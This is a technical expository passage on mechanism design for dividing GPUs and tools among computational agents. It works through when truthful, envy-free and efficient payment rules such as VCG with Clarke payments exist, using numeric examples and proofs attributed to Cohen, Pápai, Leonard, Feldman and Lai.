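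*On the equivalence of c-potentiability and c-path boundedness* (Bartz, Bauschke and Gao, 2025) discusses the same failure in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest ways to move goods from one set of places to another. The mathematics is closely related, and an infinite transport cost effectively deletes an arc. The paper describes a case with infinitely many points in which no cycle violates the condition, yet no suitable numbers exist. If every point can be reached from every other, the cycle condition is again sufficient.

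Some truthfulness arcs could also be missing if, for example, agents had to support their reports with usage logs, which would make some misreports impossible. The cycle test would still be enough with finitely many profiles, because a missing arc only removes a limit on the payments, but it might not be enough with infinitely many.

### A rule that passes each test but not both

A rule can be cyclically monotone and locally efficient and still have a negative cycle that mixes envy arcs with truthfulness arcs. Cohen and colleagues prove this with one divisible resource and three agents.

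GPU capacity can serve as the resource, since some schedulers already divide it finely. *Scepsy* (2026) describes a scheduler for agent workflows that gives each language model in a workflow a fractional share, such as 1.66 GPUs, based on how long the models take to run. If GPUs could only be assigned whole, a small model that accounts for a thirteenth of the work on a four-GPU pool would occupy a quarter of the pool.

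Suppose the coordinator divides a GPU pool among three agents, each of which values a share in proportion to its size. The whole pool is worth 1.0 or 1.2 to agent 1 and 2.0 or 2.2 to agent 2. Agent 3 does background work that is worth 0. If agents 1 and 2 both report their low values, they each get 0.4 of the pool, and agent 3 gets the remaining 0.2. If either reports its high value, they each get 0.5 and agent 3 gets nothing.

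The rule is locally efficient. Agents 1 and 2 always have equal shares, and agent 3, which gets no value from the pool, never has a larger share than they do, so no exchange of shares would raise total value. Charging nothing is envy-free, but it is not truthful, because an agent with a low value could report a high one and get an extra tenth of the pool for free.

The rule is also cyclically monotone, because each agent has at most two possible valuations, so it is enough to compare pairs of reports, and an agent's share never falls when its report rises. To make the rule truthful, the coordinator can charge agent 1 a fee of 0.11 if it alone reports high, charge agent 2 a fee of 0.21 if it alone reports high, and otherwise charge nothing. The extra tenth of the pool is worth 0.10 to agent 1 if its value is low and 0.12 if its value is high, so it is worth the fee only in the high case. The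 same is true for agent 2, which values the extra tenth at 0.20 or 0.22. But when agent 1 alone reports high, it pays 0.11 for half the pool while agent 2 gets the other half for nothing, so agent 1 envies agent 2.

No other payments do better. Agents 1 and 2 have equal shares at every profile, so they must pay the same amount, or the one that pays more will envy the other. This common payment is $q_{LL}$ when both report low, $q_{HL}$ when only agent 1 reports high, $q_{LH}$ when only agent 2 does, and $q_{HH}$ when both do.

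There are two ways to get from the low-low profile to the high-high profile. First let agent 1 raise its report. Its share grows by a tenth, and if its value is really 1.2, it must not prefer to report low, so

$$q_{HL} - q_{LL} \;\leq\; 0.1 \times 1.2 = 0.12$$

When agent 2 then raises its report too, its share stays at 0.5. Under a truthful rule, an agent's payment cannot change if its new report leaves its share the same, so $q_{HH} = q_{HL}$, and $q_{HH}$ is at most 0.12 above $q_{LL}$.

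Now let agent 2 go first. If its value is really 2.0, it must not gain by reporting high, so

$$q_{LH} - q_{LL} \;\geq\; 0.1 \times 2.0 = 0.20$$

When agent 1 follows, its share does not change, so $q_{HH} = q_{LH}$, and $q_{HH}$ is at least 0.20 above $q_{LL}$. The difference between the two payments cannot be both at most 0.12 and at least 0.20, so no payments are both truthful and envy-free.

Envy-freeness requires the coordinator to price the extra tenth of the pool the same for both agents, but truthfulness requires a price between 0.10 and 0.12 for agent 1 and between 0.20 and 0.22 for agent 2.

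### The contradiction as a cycle of eight arcs

The combined graph for this rule has 12 vertices, one for each of the three agents at each of the four profiles. The contradiction corresponds to a cycle through the eight vertices that belong to agents 1 and 2. In the table, each profile lists agent 1's report first, and each arc starts where the previous one ended.

| From | To | Kind of arc | Weight |
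|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, low-low | Agent 1, high-low | Truthfulness | 0.12 |
| Agent 1, high-low | Agent 2, high-low | Envy | 0 |
| Agent 2, high-low | Agent 2, high-high | Truthfulness | 0 |
| Agent 2, high-high | Agent 1, high-high | Envy | 0 |
| Agent 1, high-high | Agent 1, low-high | Truthfulness | 0 |
| Agent 1, low-high | Agent 2, low-high | Envy | 0 |
| Agent 2, low-high | Agent 2, low-low | Truthfulness | −0.20 |
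| Agent 2, low-low | Agent 1, low-low | Envy | 0 |

The envy arcs all have weight 0 because agents 1 and 2 have equal shares. Two of the truthfulness arcs also have weight 0 because the agent's share stays at 0.5. The cycle's total weight is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, so by the theorem no payments can make the rule both truthful and envy-free. In general, the weight of this cycle is a tenth of the difference between agent 1's high value and agent 2's low value. Cohen and colleagues also use negative cycles to calculate how close a rule can come to achieving both properties.

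Two details in their version need correcting. Their illustrative numbers give agent 1 a value of 1 and agent 2 a value of 2 whether the report is high or low. The high and low valuations are then identical, so an allocation rule cannot respond differently to them. The argument allows distinct values, such as those used for the GPU pool. Their list of arcs also misprints the label of the negative-weight arc in reverse. The arc should run from the low-high profile to the low-low profile, and its listed weight is correct.

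Cohen and colleagues note that such a cycle needs at least eight vertices. If only agent 1's report changes along a cycle, the cycle can enter or leave each profile only through agent 1's vertex. A cycle that leaves this vertex along an envy arc must then return to it before moving to another profile, so it breaks up into cycles that each contain only one kind of arc, which the separate tests already cover. A mixed cycle therefore needs at least two agents whose reports change, and each report has to change back. The changes must also alternate between the agents, so the cycle needs at least four truthfulness arcs and four envy arcs to link them.

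If only one agent's valuation is unknown, any rule that passes both tests has a single set of payments that is both truthful and envy-free. To find it, the coordinator takes truthful payments for that agent and, at each profile, shifts a set of envy-free payments up or down together until that agent's payment matches its truthful one. With two or more unknown valuations, this may fail. The GPU pool rule, for example, has payments that make it truthful and payments that make it envy-free, but none that do both. Testing every possible lie and separately checking every profile for envy would not reveal this conflict.

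### When the conflict disappears

The result in the pool example depends on how far apart the agents' values are. If agent 1's high value were 2.1 instead of 1.2, the extra tenth would be worth 0.10 to it when its value is low and 0.21 when its value is high. The coordinator could then charge 0.205 each to agents 1 and 2 whenever either reports high, and nothing otherwise. This price lies between the low and high values for both agents, and is low enough that neither would rather have agent 3's empty share for free.

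When the agents' possible values have no gaps, overlapping values are no longer enough. Heydenreich and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many outcomes, agents' valuations vary continuously with their private information, and the possible states of that information form a connected set, then truthfulness fixes each agent's payment except for an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can each value the pool at anything from 1 to 3, and the coordinator counts a report as high if it is above 1.1 for agent 1 or above 2.1 for agent 2. The price of the extra tenth must then be exactly 0.11 for agent 1 and 0.21 for agent 2, so no common price exists even though the agents have the same range of values. With a threshold of 1.5 for both, a common price of 0.15 would work.

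Widening the range of possible valuations can only make it harder to secure both properties. If the rule's allocations for the old profiles stay the same, new valuations only add vertices and arcs to the graph, so any existing negative cycle remains.

The pool rule is also far from efficient. Agent 2 values the pool most at every profile, so an efficient rule would always give agent 2 the whole pool. When both agents report low, the total value is 1.2 under the pool rule and 2.0 under the efficient one. The coordinator can make the efficient rule both truthful and envy-free here by charging agent 2 a fixed 1.5. No agent envies another, because 1.5 is less than the pool is worth to agent 2 and more than it is worth to anyone else. No agent gains by misreporting, because reports don't change the outcome.

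The counterexample leaves open whether an efficient rule can have a negative cycle. *Truth and Envy in Capacitated Allocation Games* (2010) points out that an efficient rule's truthful payments and envy-free payments need not overlap. In *Mechanisms and impossibilities for truthful, envy-free allocations*, Feldman and Lai prove that for some kinds of demand they do not overlap even if the coordinator is willing to pay subsidies.

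## For which kinds of demand does the standard truthful mechanism also prevent envy?

Whether an efficient rule has payments that are both truthful and envy-free depends on what the agents want. The VCG mechanism with Clarke payments is truthful for every kind of demand. It also prevents envy in several common cases, such as when each agent can use only one item or when items are worth at least as much together as separately.

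### Why the payments must come from the VCG family

When there are finitely many possible allocations and every agent's set of possible valuations is connected, the VCG mechanisms are the only ones that are both efficient and truthful. A set is connected if gradual changes can turn any valuation in it into any other without leaving the set. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, gave an early version of this result, and Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended it to smaller sets of valuations.

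The lecture notes in Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) give a short proof. Keep the other agents' reports constant and let one agent's report change gradually until the allocation switches from $x$ to $y$. Let $v$ be the agent's valuation just before the switch and $v'$ its valuation just after. Let $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ be the agent's payments for the two allocations. An agent with either valuation must not gain by reporting the other, so

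$$v(y) - v(x) \;\leq\; p(y) - p(x) \;\leq\; v'(y) - v'(x)$$

Since $v$ and $v'$ are almost identical, the two limits almost coincide, and they fix the difference between the two prices. If the set of valuations is connected, a chain of such switches links any two allocations the agent can bring about, so truthfulness fixes all the price differences. VCG payments are truthful, so any other truthful payments for the same allocations can differ from them only in the term $h_i$.

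Most of the kinds of demand discussed below are connected, because an agent's values can shrink gradually to zero and then grow into any other pattern. Gaps between the possible values can allow other truthful payment rules. In Brown University's example, every agent values a single item at a whole number. The winner can then pay half a unit more than the second-highest report, or its own report if there is a tie, and no agent can gain by lying. With values of 10, 7 and 4 for a GPU slot, agent 1 would pay 7.5 instead of 7.

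Wider gaps between an agent's possible valuations allow a wider choice of truthful payments. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example in which the seller knows that a bidder wants exactly one of two items and values it at 4 or more, but does not know which one. The bidder values item A at 5, while one rival offers 3 for item B and another offers 1 for item A. The Clarke payment is 1, but a flat price of 4 for whichever item the bidder wants is also truthful and efficient. A coordinator might similarly know that an agent's job can run on either of two machines but never needs both.

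Such gaps never undermine a positive result, because ruling out some valuations cannot make truthfulness and envy-freeness harder to achieve together. But a proof that no mechanism has both properties may depend on VCG being the only option, and may fail if agents can report values only in whole credits.

### Pápai's test for envy

With VCG payments, the coordinator can choose only the terms $h_i$. Pápai (2003), in *Groves sealed bid auctions of heterogeneous objects with fair prices*, applied the no-envy condition to these mechanisms and obtained a simple inequality.

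Let $V$ be the total value of the efficient allocation. In a VCG mechanism, agent $i$'s utility is

$$u_i = V - h_i$$

Agent $j$ pays $h_j$ minus the value received by everybody except $j$, which is $h_j - V + v_j(a_j)$. If agent $i$ had agent $j$'s bundle and payment, its utility would therefore be

$$v_i(a_j) - v_j(a_j) + V - h_j$$

Agent $i$ does not envy agent $j$ if its actual utility is at least this large. $V$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

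$$h_i - h_j \;\leq\; v_j(a_j) - v_i(a_j)$$

The left side equals $u_j - u_i$, the amount by which agent $j$ is better off than agent $i$. The right side is how much more agent $j$ values its own bundle than agent $i$ would value it. So agent $j$ can be better off than agent $i$ by at most this difference in how they value agent $j$'s bundle.

For the slot worth 10, 7 and 4, the second-price rule has $h_1 = 7$ and $h_2 = h_3 = 10$. Agent 2 does not envy agent 1, because $h_2 - h_1 = 3$ and agent 1 values the slot at 3 more than agent 2 does. The rule with unequal rebates fails the test for agents 2 and 3. Neither gets the slot, so the right side of the test is 0, but $h_3 - h_2 = 7 - 4 = 3$.

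The inequality is easy to check at one profile but hard to satisfy at all of them. The function $h_i$ cannot depend on agent $i$'s report, and $h_j$ cannot depend on agent $j$'s, but the limit on the right side can depend on every agent's report. The coordinator has to choose the functions so that their difference stays within that limit whatever the agents report.

With Clarke payments, $h_i$ is the highest total value that the agents other than $i$ could reach, written $V^{-i}$ from here on. The test then becomes

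$$V^{-j} \;\geq\; V^{-i} + v_i(a_j) - v_j(a_j)$$

### Resources that do not compete for an agent's attention

Suppose first that valuations are additive, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its items. This fits agents with many independent batch jobs, for which an extra GPU-hour is equally useful however many they already have. The efficient allocation gives each item to the agent that values it most, and with Clarke payments this is equivalent to running a separate second-price auction for each item. Each auction is truthful and envy-free, and so is the combination.

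Valuations are superadditive if a bundle is worth at least as much as the sum of its parts, however it is split up. Additive valuations are a special case. A typical example is an agent whose model is too large for one GPU, so it values two GPUs together far more than either one alone. Other examples are a dataset and the tool that reads it, or a browser and the login that a task requires. Pápai shows that some VCG mechanisms, including the one with Clarke payments, always prevent envy when valuations are superadditive, and describes all the mechanisms that do.

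Clarke payments prevent envy when valuations are superadditive. If agent $j$ were absent, the coordinator could add $j$'s bundle to agent $i$'s and leave the other bundles unchanged. Because $i$'s valuation is superadditive, this would raise the total value of the agents other than $j$ by at least $v_i(a_j)$. Agent $j$'s presence therefore reduces their total value by at least $v_i(a_j)$, and the Clarke payment charges $j$ for this loss. So agent $i$ would gain nothing by buying $j$'s bundle at $j$'s price. Since a truthful agent never loses by taking part, $i$ is at least as well off with its own bundle at its own price.

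For example, suppose agent 1 values a pair of GPUs at 10 and a single GPU at nothing, agent 2 values each GPU at 3 and the pair at 6, and agent 3 values each at 4 and the pair at 8. Agent 1 gets both GPUs and pays 8, the value agent 3 would have got from them. If they bought the pair at that price, agent 3 would break even and agent 2 would lose 2.

Goko and colleagues point out that superadditive valuations form a convex set, so Holmstrom's theorem applies and there is no efficient, truthful alternative to VCG. They also note that the efficient allocation is easy to find with additive valuations but NP-hard to find in general with superadditive ones, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the number of items grows. A coordinator that uses an approximate solution can't assume that Clarke payments are still truthful, because the argument for truthfulness depends on the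 allocation maximising total reported value.

The argument about envy also fails if an agent can use only a limited number of items. Giving $j$'s bundle to agent $i$ may then add nothing, because $i$ is already using as many items as it can from its own bundle.

### One tool per agent

The strictest limit is one item per agent, as when each agent runs on a single machine or can hold only one licence at a time. Leonard (1983), in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*, studied the same problem with people and jobs and showed that Clarke payments also prevent envy in this case.

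Suppose two agents can each use one of two tools:

| | Tool a | Tool b | Receives | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | a | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | b | 0 |

The efficient allocation has a total value of 4. Without agent 1, agent 2 would still take tool b and get 2 from it, so agent 1's presence doesn't reduce agent 2's value. Agent 2's presence doesn't reduce agent 1's value either, so both payments are zero. Agent 1 likes both tools equally and agent 2 prefers the one it has, so neither envies the other.

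Pápai's test gives the same result. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 2, so the left side is 0 in both directions. The right side is 0 in one direction, because agent 2 values tool b no more than agent 1 does, and 1 in the other, because agent 1 values tool a at 1 more than agent 2 does. Both inequalities therefore hold.

Payments can be positive. In the earlier example, agent 1 values tools a and b at 5 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 4 and 3. Agent 1 gets tool a and has to pay between 1 and 3 more than agent 2 to prevent envy. Without agent 1, agent 2 would take tool a and have a value of 4 instead of 3, so agent 1's Clarke payment is 1. Agent 2's payment is zero because agent 1 takes tool a whether or not agent 2 is present. The difference of 1 is the smallest that prevents envy, as it was with the single slot.

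### The same limit for every agent

Many agents fall between these extremes. A worker process might be able to run only four jobs at once, or a language model might have room in its context for the instructions of only ten tools. An agent's capacity is the largest number of items it can get value from. For an agent with capacity $c$, a bundle is worth the sum of the $c$ highest values the agent assigns to items in it. A capacity of 1 gives Leonard's case, and unlimited capacity gives additive valuations.

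Cohen and colleagues prove that with Clarke payments, no agent envies another whose capacity is equal to or lower than its own. If all capacities are equal, there is no envy. An operator that runs many copies of the same agent, each with the same number of job slots, meets this condition even if the copies work on very different tasks. The result also covers multiple identical units of each item and divisible resources, such as hours on a machine. Clarke payments can cause envy when capacities differ.

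Leonard's proof uses linear programming duality. Cohen and colleagues could not see how to extend that approach to larger capacities, so they instead track how items move between agents when one agent joins.

Let agent $i$ have at least as much capacity as agent $j$. By Pápai's test, $i$ does not envy $j$ if

$$V^{-j} \;\geq\; V^{-i} + v_i(a_j) - v_j(a_j)$$

$V^{-j}$ is the highest value that any allocation without agent $j$ can reach, so it is enough to find one such allocation that is worth at least as much as the right side. Cohen and colleagues build one by taking the best allocation without agent $i$ and putting $i$ in $j$'s place.

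Comparing the best allocation without $i$ to the best allocation for everybody shows which items have to move. An arrow runs from an agent to each item that it has only when $i$ is present, and from each item to the agent that has it only when $i$ is absent. These arrows form a flow, which splits into separate routes. Along a route, agent $i$ takes an item from another agent, that agent takes a replacement from a third, and so on, until some agent takes an unused item or goes without a replacement. All the routes can be assumed to start at agent $i$, because any other change would either raise the value of one of the two allocations, which is impossible since both are optimal, or leave their values unchanged, so that it can be ignored.

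The new allocation starts as the best one without $i$, and three kinds of change then take everything away from agent $j$:

1. If $j$ has an item in both allocations, the coordinator gives it to $i$. The total changes by the difference between $i$'s and $j$'s values for that item, which is the amount that the test requires.
2. If $j$ has an item $x$ only when $i$ is present, one of the routes runs from $i$ through $j$ to $x$. The coordinator follows this route but stops at $j$, so that $i$ takes the first item on the route, the agents in between exchange items, and $j$ gives one up without getting $x$ in return.
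3. If a route ends at $j$, the coordinator follows it to the end. This cannot lower the total, since otherwise undoing the route would improve the best allocation for everybody.

The second change must raise the total by at least $v_i(x) - v_j(x)$. If it didn't, the coordinator could take the best allocation for everybody, undo this part of the route, and pass $x$ from $j$ to $i$. Every agent would have as many items as before, but the total value would be higher, which is impossible.

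Agent $j$ now has nothing, and $i$ has as many items as $j$ had in the best allocation without $i$. That number is within $j$'s capacity, so it is also within $i$'s, which makes the new allocation feasible. Adding up the changes shows that the new allocation is worth at least as much as the test requires. If $i$ had the lower capacity, it might not have room for all of these items.

The two agents who value the tools at (5, 2) and (4, 3) are a small example of the rerouting. Without agent 1, agent 2 has tool a, and the total is 4. When agent 1 joins, it takes tool a from agent 2, and agent 2 takes the unused tool b. If the coordinator stops the rerouting at agent 2, agent 1 has tool a, agent 2 has nothing, and the total is 5. The test requires a total of at least 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, so agent 1 does not envy agent 2.

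In the other direction, agent 1 has tool a whether or not agent 2 is there. Giving tool a to agent 2 yields a total of 4, which is what the test requires (5 + 4 − 5 = 4). Agent 2 is therefore indifferent, since it gets 3 from tool b for free and would get 4 − 1 = 3 from tool a at a price of 1.

### Only two items, or only yes-or-no values

Feldman and Lai prove that when there are only two items, an efficient, truthful and envy-free mechanism exists for any number of agents with any known capacities, even unequal ones. The mechanism cannot always use Clarke payments.

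For two agents and two items, Cohen and colleagues set $h_1$ to the higher of agent 2's values for a single item, and $h_2$ to the higher of agent 1's. These payments prevent envy whenever the pair is worth no more to either agent than the two items separately. In the example with values (2, 2) and (1, 2), both agents pay zero, even if agent 2 can use both tools. The drawback is that the coordinator may have to subsidize an agent that contributes nothing. If agent 1 has no use for either tool, agent 2 gets both, which are worth 3 to it, and agent 1's payment is 2 − 3 = −1, so the coordinator pays agent 1 a subsidy of 1.

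The other simple case is yes-or-no values, in which each item is worth either 1 or 0 to an agent. For example, an agent may need database access and a code interpreter for its task and have no use for anything else. Feldman and Lai suggest this model for people who cannot put a number on an item but can tell whether they want it. An agent that must report its needs before it starts work may be in the same position.

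With yes-or-no values, Clarke payments prevent envy even if capacities differ, but only if the coordinator breaks ties correctly. Many allocations may have the same total value, and the coordinator must choose the one that gives the most to the agent with the highest capacity, then to the agent with the next highest, and so on. Feldman and Lai give an example with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 have a capacity of 1 and agent 3 has a capacity of 2. Agents 1 and 3 want items b and c, and agent 2 wants item a. The highest possible total is 3, and the coordinator can reach it with or without giving anything to agent 1. The Clarke payments work out as follows:

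| | If ties favour agent 3 | If ties favour agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (capacity 1) | Nothing, pays 0 | b, pays 1 |
| Agent 2 (capacity 1) | a, pays 0 | a, pays 0 |
| Agent 3 (capacity 2) | b and c, pays 1 | c, pays 0 |

Agent 1 has a utility of 0 in both columns, and agents 2 and 3 each have a utility of 1. Tie-breaking cannot change these utilities, because a VCG mechanism gives each agent $V - h_i$ whichever efficient allocation the coordinator picks. But tie-breaking does affect envy. In the right-hand column, agent 1 pays 1 for item b but would rather get item c for free, as agent 3 does. In the left-hand column, agent 3 pays 1 for a bundle from which agent 1 could use only one item, so agent 1 has no reason to envy agent 3.

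The proof only needs to rule out envy toward agents with higher capacity, since the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers the rest. It again reroutes items after removing an agent. The tie-breaking rule ensures that when a low-capacity agent leaves, an agent with higher capacity keeps the same number of items, because it already had as many as it could get. The result does not extend from yes-or-no values to items worth one of two positive amounts, where Clarke payments with the same tie-breaking rule can cause envy.

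### Prices for bundles and prices for items

An envy-free mechanism sets a price for each bundle that an agent receives. A stronger requirement is that every item has its own price and each agent can buy any bundle at those prices. Item prices clear the market if every agent receives a bundle that it likes best at those prices and any unsold item has a price of zero. The resulting allocation is efficient, and it is envy-free because an agent that preferred another's bundle could have bought it at the same price.

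If each agent can use only one item, or if valuations are additive, Clarke payments are themselves market-clearing item prices. When several agents have limited capacities above 1, market-clearing prices still exist, but they may reward lying. Suppose two agents, each with a capacity of 2, want three tools:

| | Tool a | Tool b | Tool c | Receives | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | a and b | 2 |
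| Agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | c | 0 |

Without agent 1, agent 2 would have two tools worth 4 instead of one worth 2, so agent 1 pays 2. Agent 2 gets 2 from tool c, and it would also get 4 − 2 = 2 from agent 1's bundle at agent 1's price, so it does not envy agent 1.

Item prices would have to be higher. Agent 2 has room for another tool and would buy a or b if either cost less than 2. Each must cost at least 2 for the market to clear, so agent 1 pays at least 4 and has a utility of at most 2.

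If agent 1 hides its interest in tool b, it gets only tool a, and agent 2 gets b and c. In a truthful mechanism, the price of tool a cannot depend on how much agent 1 says it is worth, as long as agent 1 gets the same bundle. If agent 1 valued tool a at only 0.01, the efficient allocation would still give it to agent 1, because agent 2 can use only two tools, so the price could be at most 0.01. The same argument works for any smaller value, so the price must be zero. Agent 1 therefore gets tool a free, for a utility of 3, more than it could get by being honest.

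Cohen and colleagues prove with a different example that no truthful mechanism can always set market-clearing item prices when all agents have the same capacity of 2 or more. The argument above requires agent 1 to have very small values as well as large ones, but Feldman and Lai state that truthful item prices are impossible even when capacities are equal and all values are yes-or-no.

With superadditive valuations, market-clearing item prices may not exist. Suppose three agents each need a different pair out of three GPUs, and each values its pair at 2. Only one agent can get its pair, and the third GPU is useless by itself, so it must be free. To keep the two losing agents from buying, each GPU in the winning pair must cost at least 2, so the winner would have to pay at least 4 for a pair worth 2. Pricing the pair as a bundle avoids this problem, because the winner pays 2 and nobody envies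 it.

In *Truth, envy, and truthful market clearing bundle pricing* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2011), the coordinator "shrink-wraps" the items into bundles and sets one price for each bundle. Agents can choose between bundles but cannot open them. In the paper's settings, these prices clear the market and are truthful.

This means agents can still have some complaints about an envy-free allocation. In the example with three tools, agent 1 pays 2 for two tools, or 1 each. Agent 2 would buy one of them at that price, since it values each at 2 and has room for it. Envy-freeness allows this because it only compares whole bundles. An operator that wants to publish a price for each tool and let agents choose freely therefore needs more than an envy-free mechanism.

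The table compares the kinds of demand. All the results assume that the coordinator finds an efficient allocation.

| Kind of demand | Example with AI agents | Do Clarke payments prevent envy? | Can market-clearing item prices be truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item per agent | Each agent runs on one machine | Yes (Leonard) | Yes |
| Additive | Independent batch jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Superadditive | Models that need several GPUs | Yes (Pápai) | Not in general, since such prices may not exist |
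| Equal capacities of 2 or more | Copies of one agent with the same number of job slots | Yes (Cohen and colleagues) | No |
| Two items, different capacities | Two tools shared by agents of different sizes | Not always, but other VCG payments do (Feldman and Lai) | No |
| Yes-or-no values, different capacities | Tools that a task either needs or does not | Yes, if ties favour higher capacity (Feldman and Lai) | No |

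## Where are truthfulness, envy-freeness and efficiency provably incompatible?

The conflict begins when agents can use different numbers of items. Cohen and colleagues give a small example with two tools. Agent 1 has a capacity of 1, so it can use only one tool, and agent 2 has a capacity of 2:

| | Capacity | Tool a | Tool b | Receives | Clarke payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | a | 1 |
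| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | b | 0 |

When both agents had a capacity of 1, these values gave zero Clarke payments and no envy. Now agent 2 would get both tools if agent 1 were absent, raising its value from 2 to 3, so agent 1 pays 1. Agent 2 still pays nothing, because agent 1 has no use for a second tool and so loses nothing when agent 2 is present. Agent 1 values the two tools equally but pays 1 for its own, while agent 2 gets the other free, so agent 1 would be 1 better off in agent 2's place.

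The same thing can happen whenever a small agent and a large one share a pool. Each agent pays only for items the other could have used, so the large agent pays nothing for items beyond what the small one could use.

### A repair for two agents

With only two agents, the VCG payments that prevented envy over two tools can be adapted to any number of tools. Let agent 1 have the smaller capacity, $c$. Cohen and colleagues set $h_1$ to the sum of agent 2's $c$ highest values for single tools, and $h_2$ to the sum of agent 1's $c$ highest values. The Clarke version of $h_1$ would sum as many of agent 2's highest values as agent 2 has capacity for, so the adaptation leaves out agent 2's extra capacity when setting agent 1's payment.

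It is easy to see why agent 2 does not envy agent 1. Suppose there are exactly enough tools to fill both capacities. (Adding worthless tools or leaving out unused ones achieves this without changing the payments.) Let $T$ be the $c$ tools that agent 1 values most. Agent 2's $c$ highest values add up to at least as much as its values for the tools in $T$, so

$$h_2 - h_1 \;\leq\; \sum_{t \in T} \left[ v_1(t) - v_2(t) \right]$$

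An efficient allocation gives agent 1 the $c$ tools for which $v_1(t) - v_2(t)$ is largest, so the sum is at most $v_1(a_1) - v_2(a_1)$, the limit in Pápai's test. The proof that agent 1 does not envy agent 2 is longer but also works by exchanging tools.

The repair is individually rational, but it can still subsidise an agent that contributes nothing. For example, if agent 1 places no value on either of two tools and agent 2 values them at 3 and 2, agent 1 receives a payment of 2.

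The coordinator must also know the capacities. Suppose agent 1 has a capacity of 2 but no use for any tool, and agent 2 has a capacity of 3 and values each of three tools at 1. Agent 1 then receives a subsidy of 1. If it could claim a capacity of 1 undetected, its subsidy would rise to 2. An operator can use this repair if it sets the capacities itself, as numbers of job slots, but not if it has to ask the agents for them.

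### Why the subsidies are unavoidable

The Clarke payment is the only efficient, truthful and individually rational option that pays no subsidies. It is not envy-free in the first example, so no mechanism has all five properties. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result without assuming individual rationality. If capacities differ and there are more items than the smallest capacity, every efficient, truthful and envy-free mechanism pays a subsidy at some profile.

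For two agents with capacities 1 and 2 and two tools, the proof needs only three profiles. The version here uses simpler numbers than theirs, and $x$ can be any positive number:

| Profile | Agent 1's values for a and b | Agent 2's values for a and b | Efficient allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x+2$, $x+1$ | 0, 0 | Agent 1 gets a |
| B | $x+2$, $x+1$ | $x$, $x$ | Agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b |
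| C | 0, 0 | $x$, $x$ | Agent 2 gets both |

The mechanism must be a VCG mechanism, so $h_1$ depends only on agent 2's report and $h_2$ only on agent 1's. When agent 2 reports zeros, agent 1 pays $h_1 = k$, a constant that cannot depend on $x$.

At profile A, agent 2 must not envy agent 1. Agent 1 values its tool at $x+2$ more than agent 2 does, so Pápai's test gives

$$h_2 \;\leq\; k + x + 2$$

Agent 1's report is the same at profile B, so $h_2$ is too. Here agent 1 must not envy agent 2, who has tool b. Agent 2 values it at 1 less than agent 1 does, so

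$$h_1 \;\leq\; h_2 - 1 \;\leq\; k + x + 1$$

Agent 2's report is the same at profile C, so this limit on $h_1$ still applies. But agent 2 now gets $2x$ from the two tools, and agent 1 pays

$$h_1 - 2x \;\leq\; k + 1 - x$$

If $x$ is greater than $k+1$, this payment is negative, so the coordinator has to pay agent 1.

Both agents' capacities matter here. If agent 2 could use only one tool, its value at profile C would be $x$ instead of $2x$, and the subsidy would be unnecessary. If agent 1 could use two tools, it would take both at profile B, and agent 2 would have nothing for agent 1 to envy.

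The argument also shows how large the subsidy must be. Individual rationality requires $k \le 0$, since otherwise agent 1 would lose by taking part when neither agent wants anything. Agent 1 must then receive at least $x-1$ at profile C. Shrinking the small margins in agent 1's values raises this minimum towards $x$, the amount the repair pays. By the same reasoning, when agent 2 values the tools at 3 and 2, no individually rational mechanism that is efficient, truthful and envy-free can pay agent 1 less than 2.

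If individual rationality is not required, an entry fee can sometimes replace the subsidy. If the coordinator knows that no tool is worth more than 100, it can add 100 to each agent's payment under the repair. Neither agent then receives money, but an agent that wants nothing may have to pay. The proof rules out such a fee only because $x$ can be arbitrarily large.

The general proof has the same structure. Let $c$ be the smallest capacity, and suppose there are $c+1$ tools, a second agent can use all of them, and all other agents report zeros. The no-envy conditions then limit $h_1$ to roughly the value of $c$ tools, but avoiding a subsidy would require $h_1$ to cover the value of all $c+1$. If one agent can use at most four GPUs and the other at most eight, the result applies to pools of five or more GPUs. In a pool of four, neither limit restricts what an agent can use, and Clarke payments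 prevent envy.

### Two small jobs and one large one

Truthfulness, envy-freeness and efficiency can be incompatible even when subsidies are allowed. Cohen and colleagues mention an example by Nisan in which no payments achieve all three. There are two identical GPUs. Agents 1 and 2 each run a small model and can use one GPU. Agent 3 runs a large model that needs both, so one GPU alone is worth nothing to it.

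Suppose agent 3 values the pair of GPUs at 5. If agent 1 values a GPU at 1 and agent 2 values one at 2, the efficient allocation gives both GPUs to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 get no GPU, so to avoid envy they must make the same payment $L$, which may be negative.

Truthfulness determines how much more each of them would have to pay to win. When agent 2 reports 2, agent 1 wins a GPU if it reports more than 3, so it must pay exactly $L+3$ if it wins. When agent 1 reports 1, agent 2 wins if it reports more than 4, so it must pay exactly $L+4$ if it wins.

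Now consider three other profiles, with agent 3's report still at 5:

| Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Who gets a GPU | What follows from envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 pays $L+3$, so agent 2 pays $L+3$ |
| 10 | 10 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 2 still pays $L+3$, so agent 1 does too |
| 1 | 10 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 still pays $L+3$, so agent 2 does too |

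In each row, agents 1 and 2 both get a GPU and must pay the same amount. Only one agent changes its report from one row to the next, and because it still gets a GPU, its payment cannot change in a truthful mechanism. Agent 2 pays $L+3$ in the last row, but agent 1 reports 1 there, and truthfulness requires agent 2 to pay $L+4$.

If a pool serves both small models and models too large for one GPU, there may therefore be no payments that make its efficient allocations both truthful and envy-free. Clarke payments would prevent envy if the pool served only one of the two kinds of model.

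### Three agents and three tools

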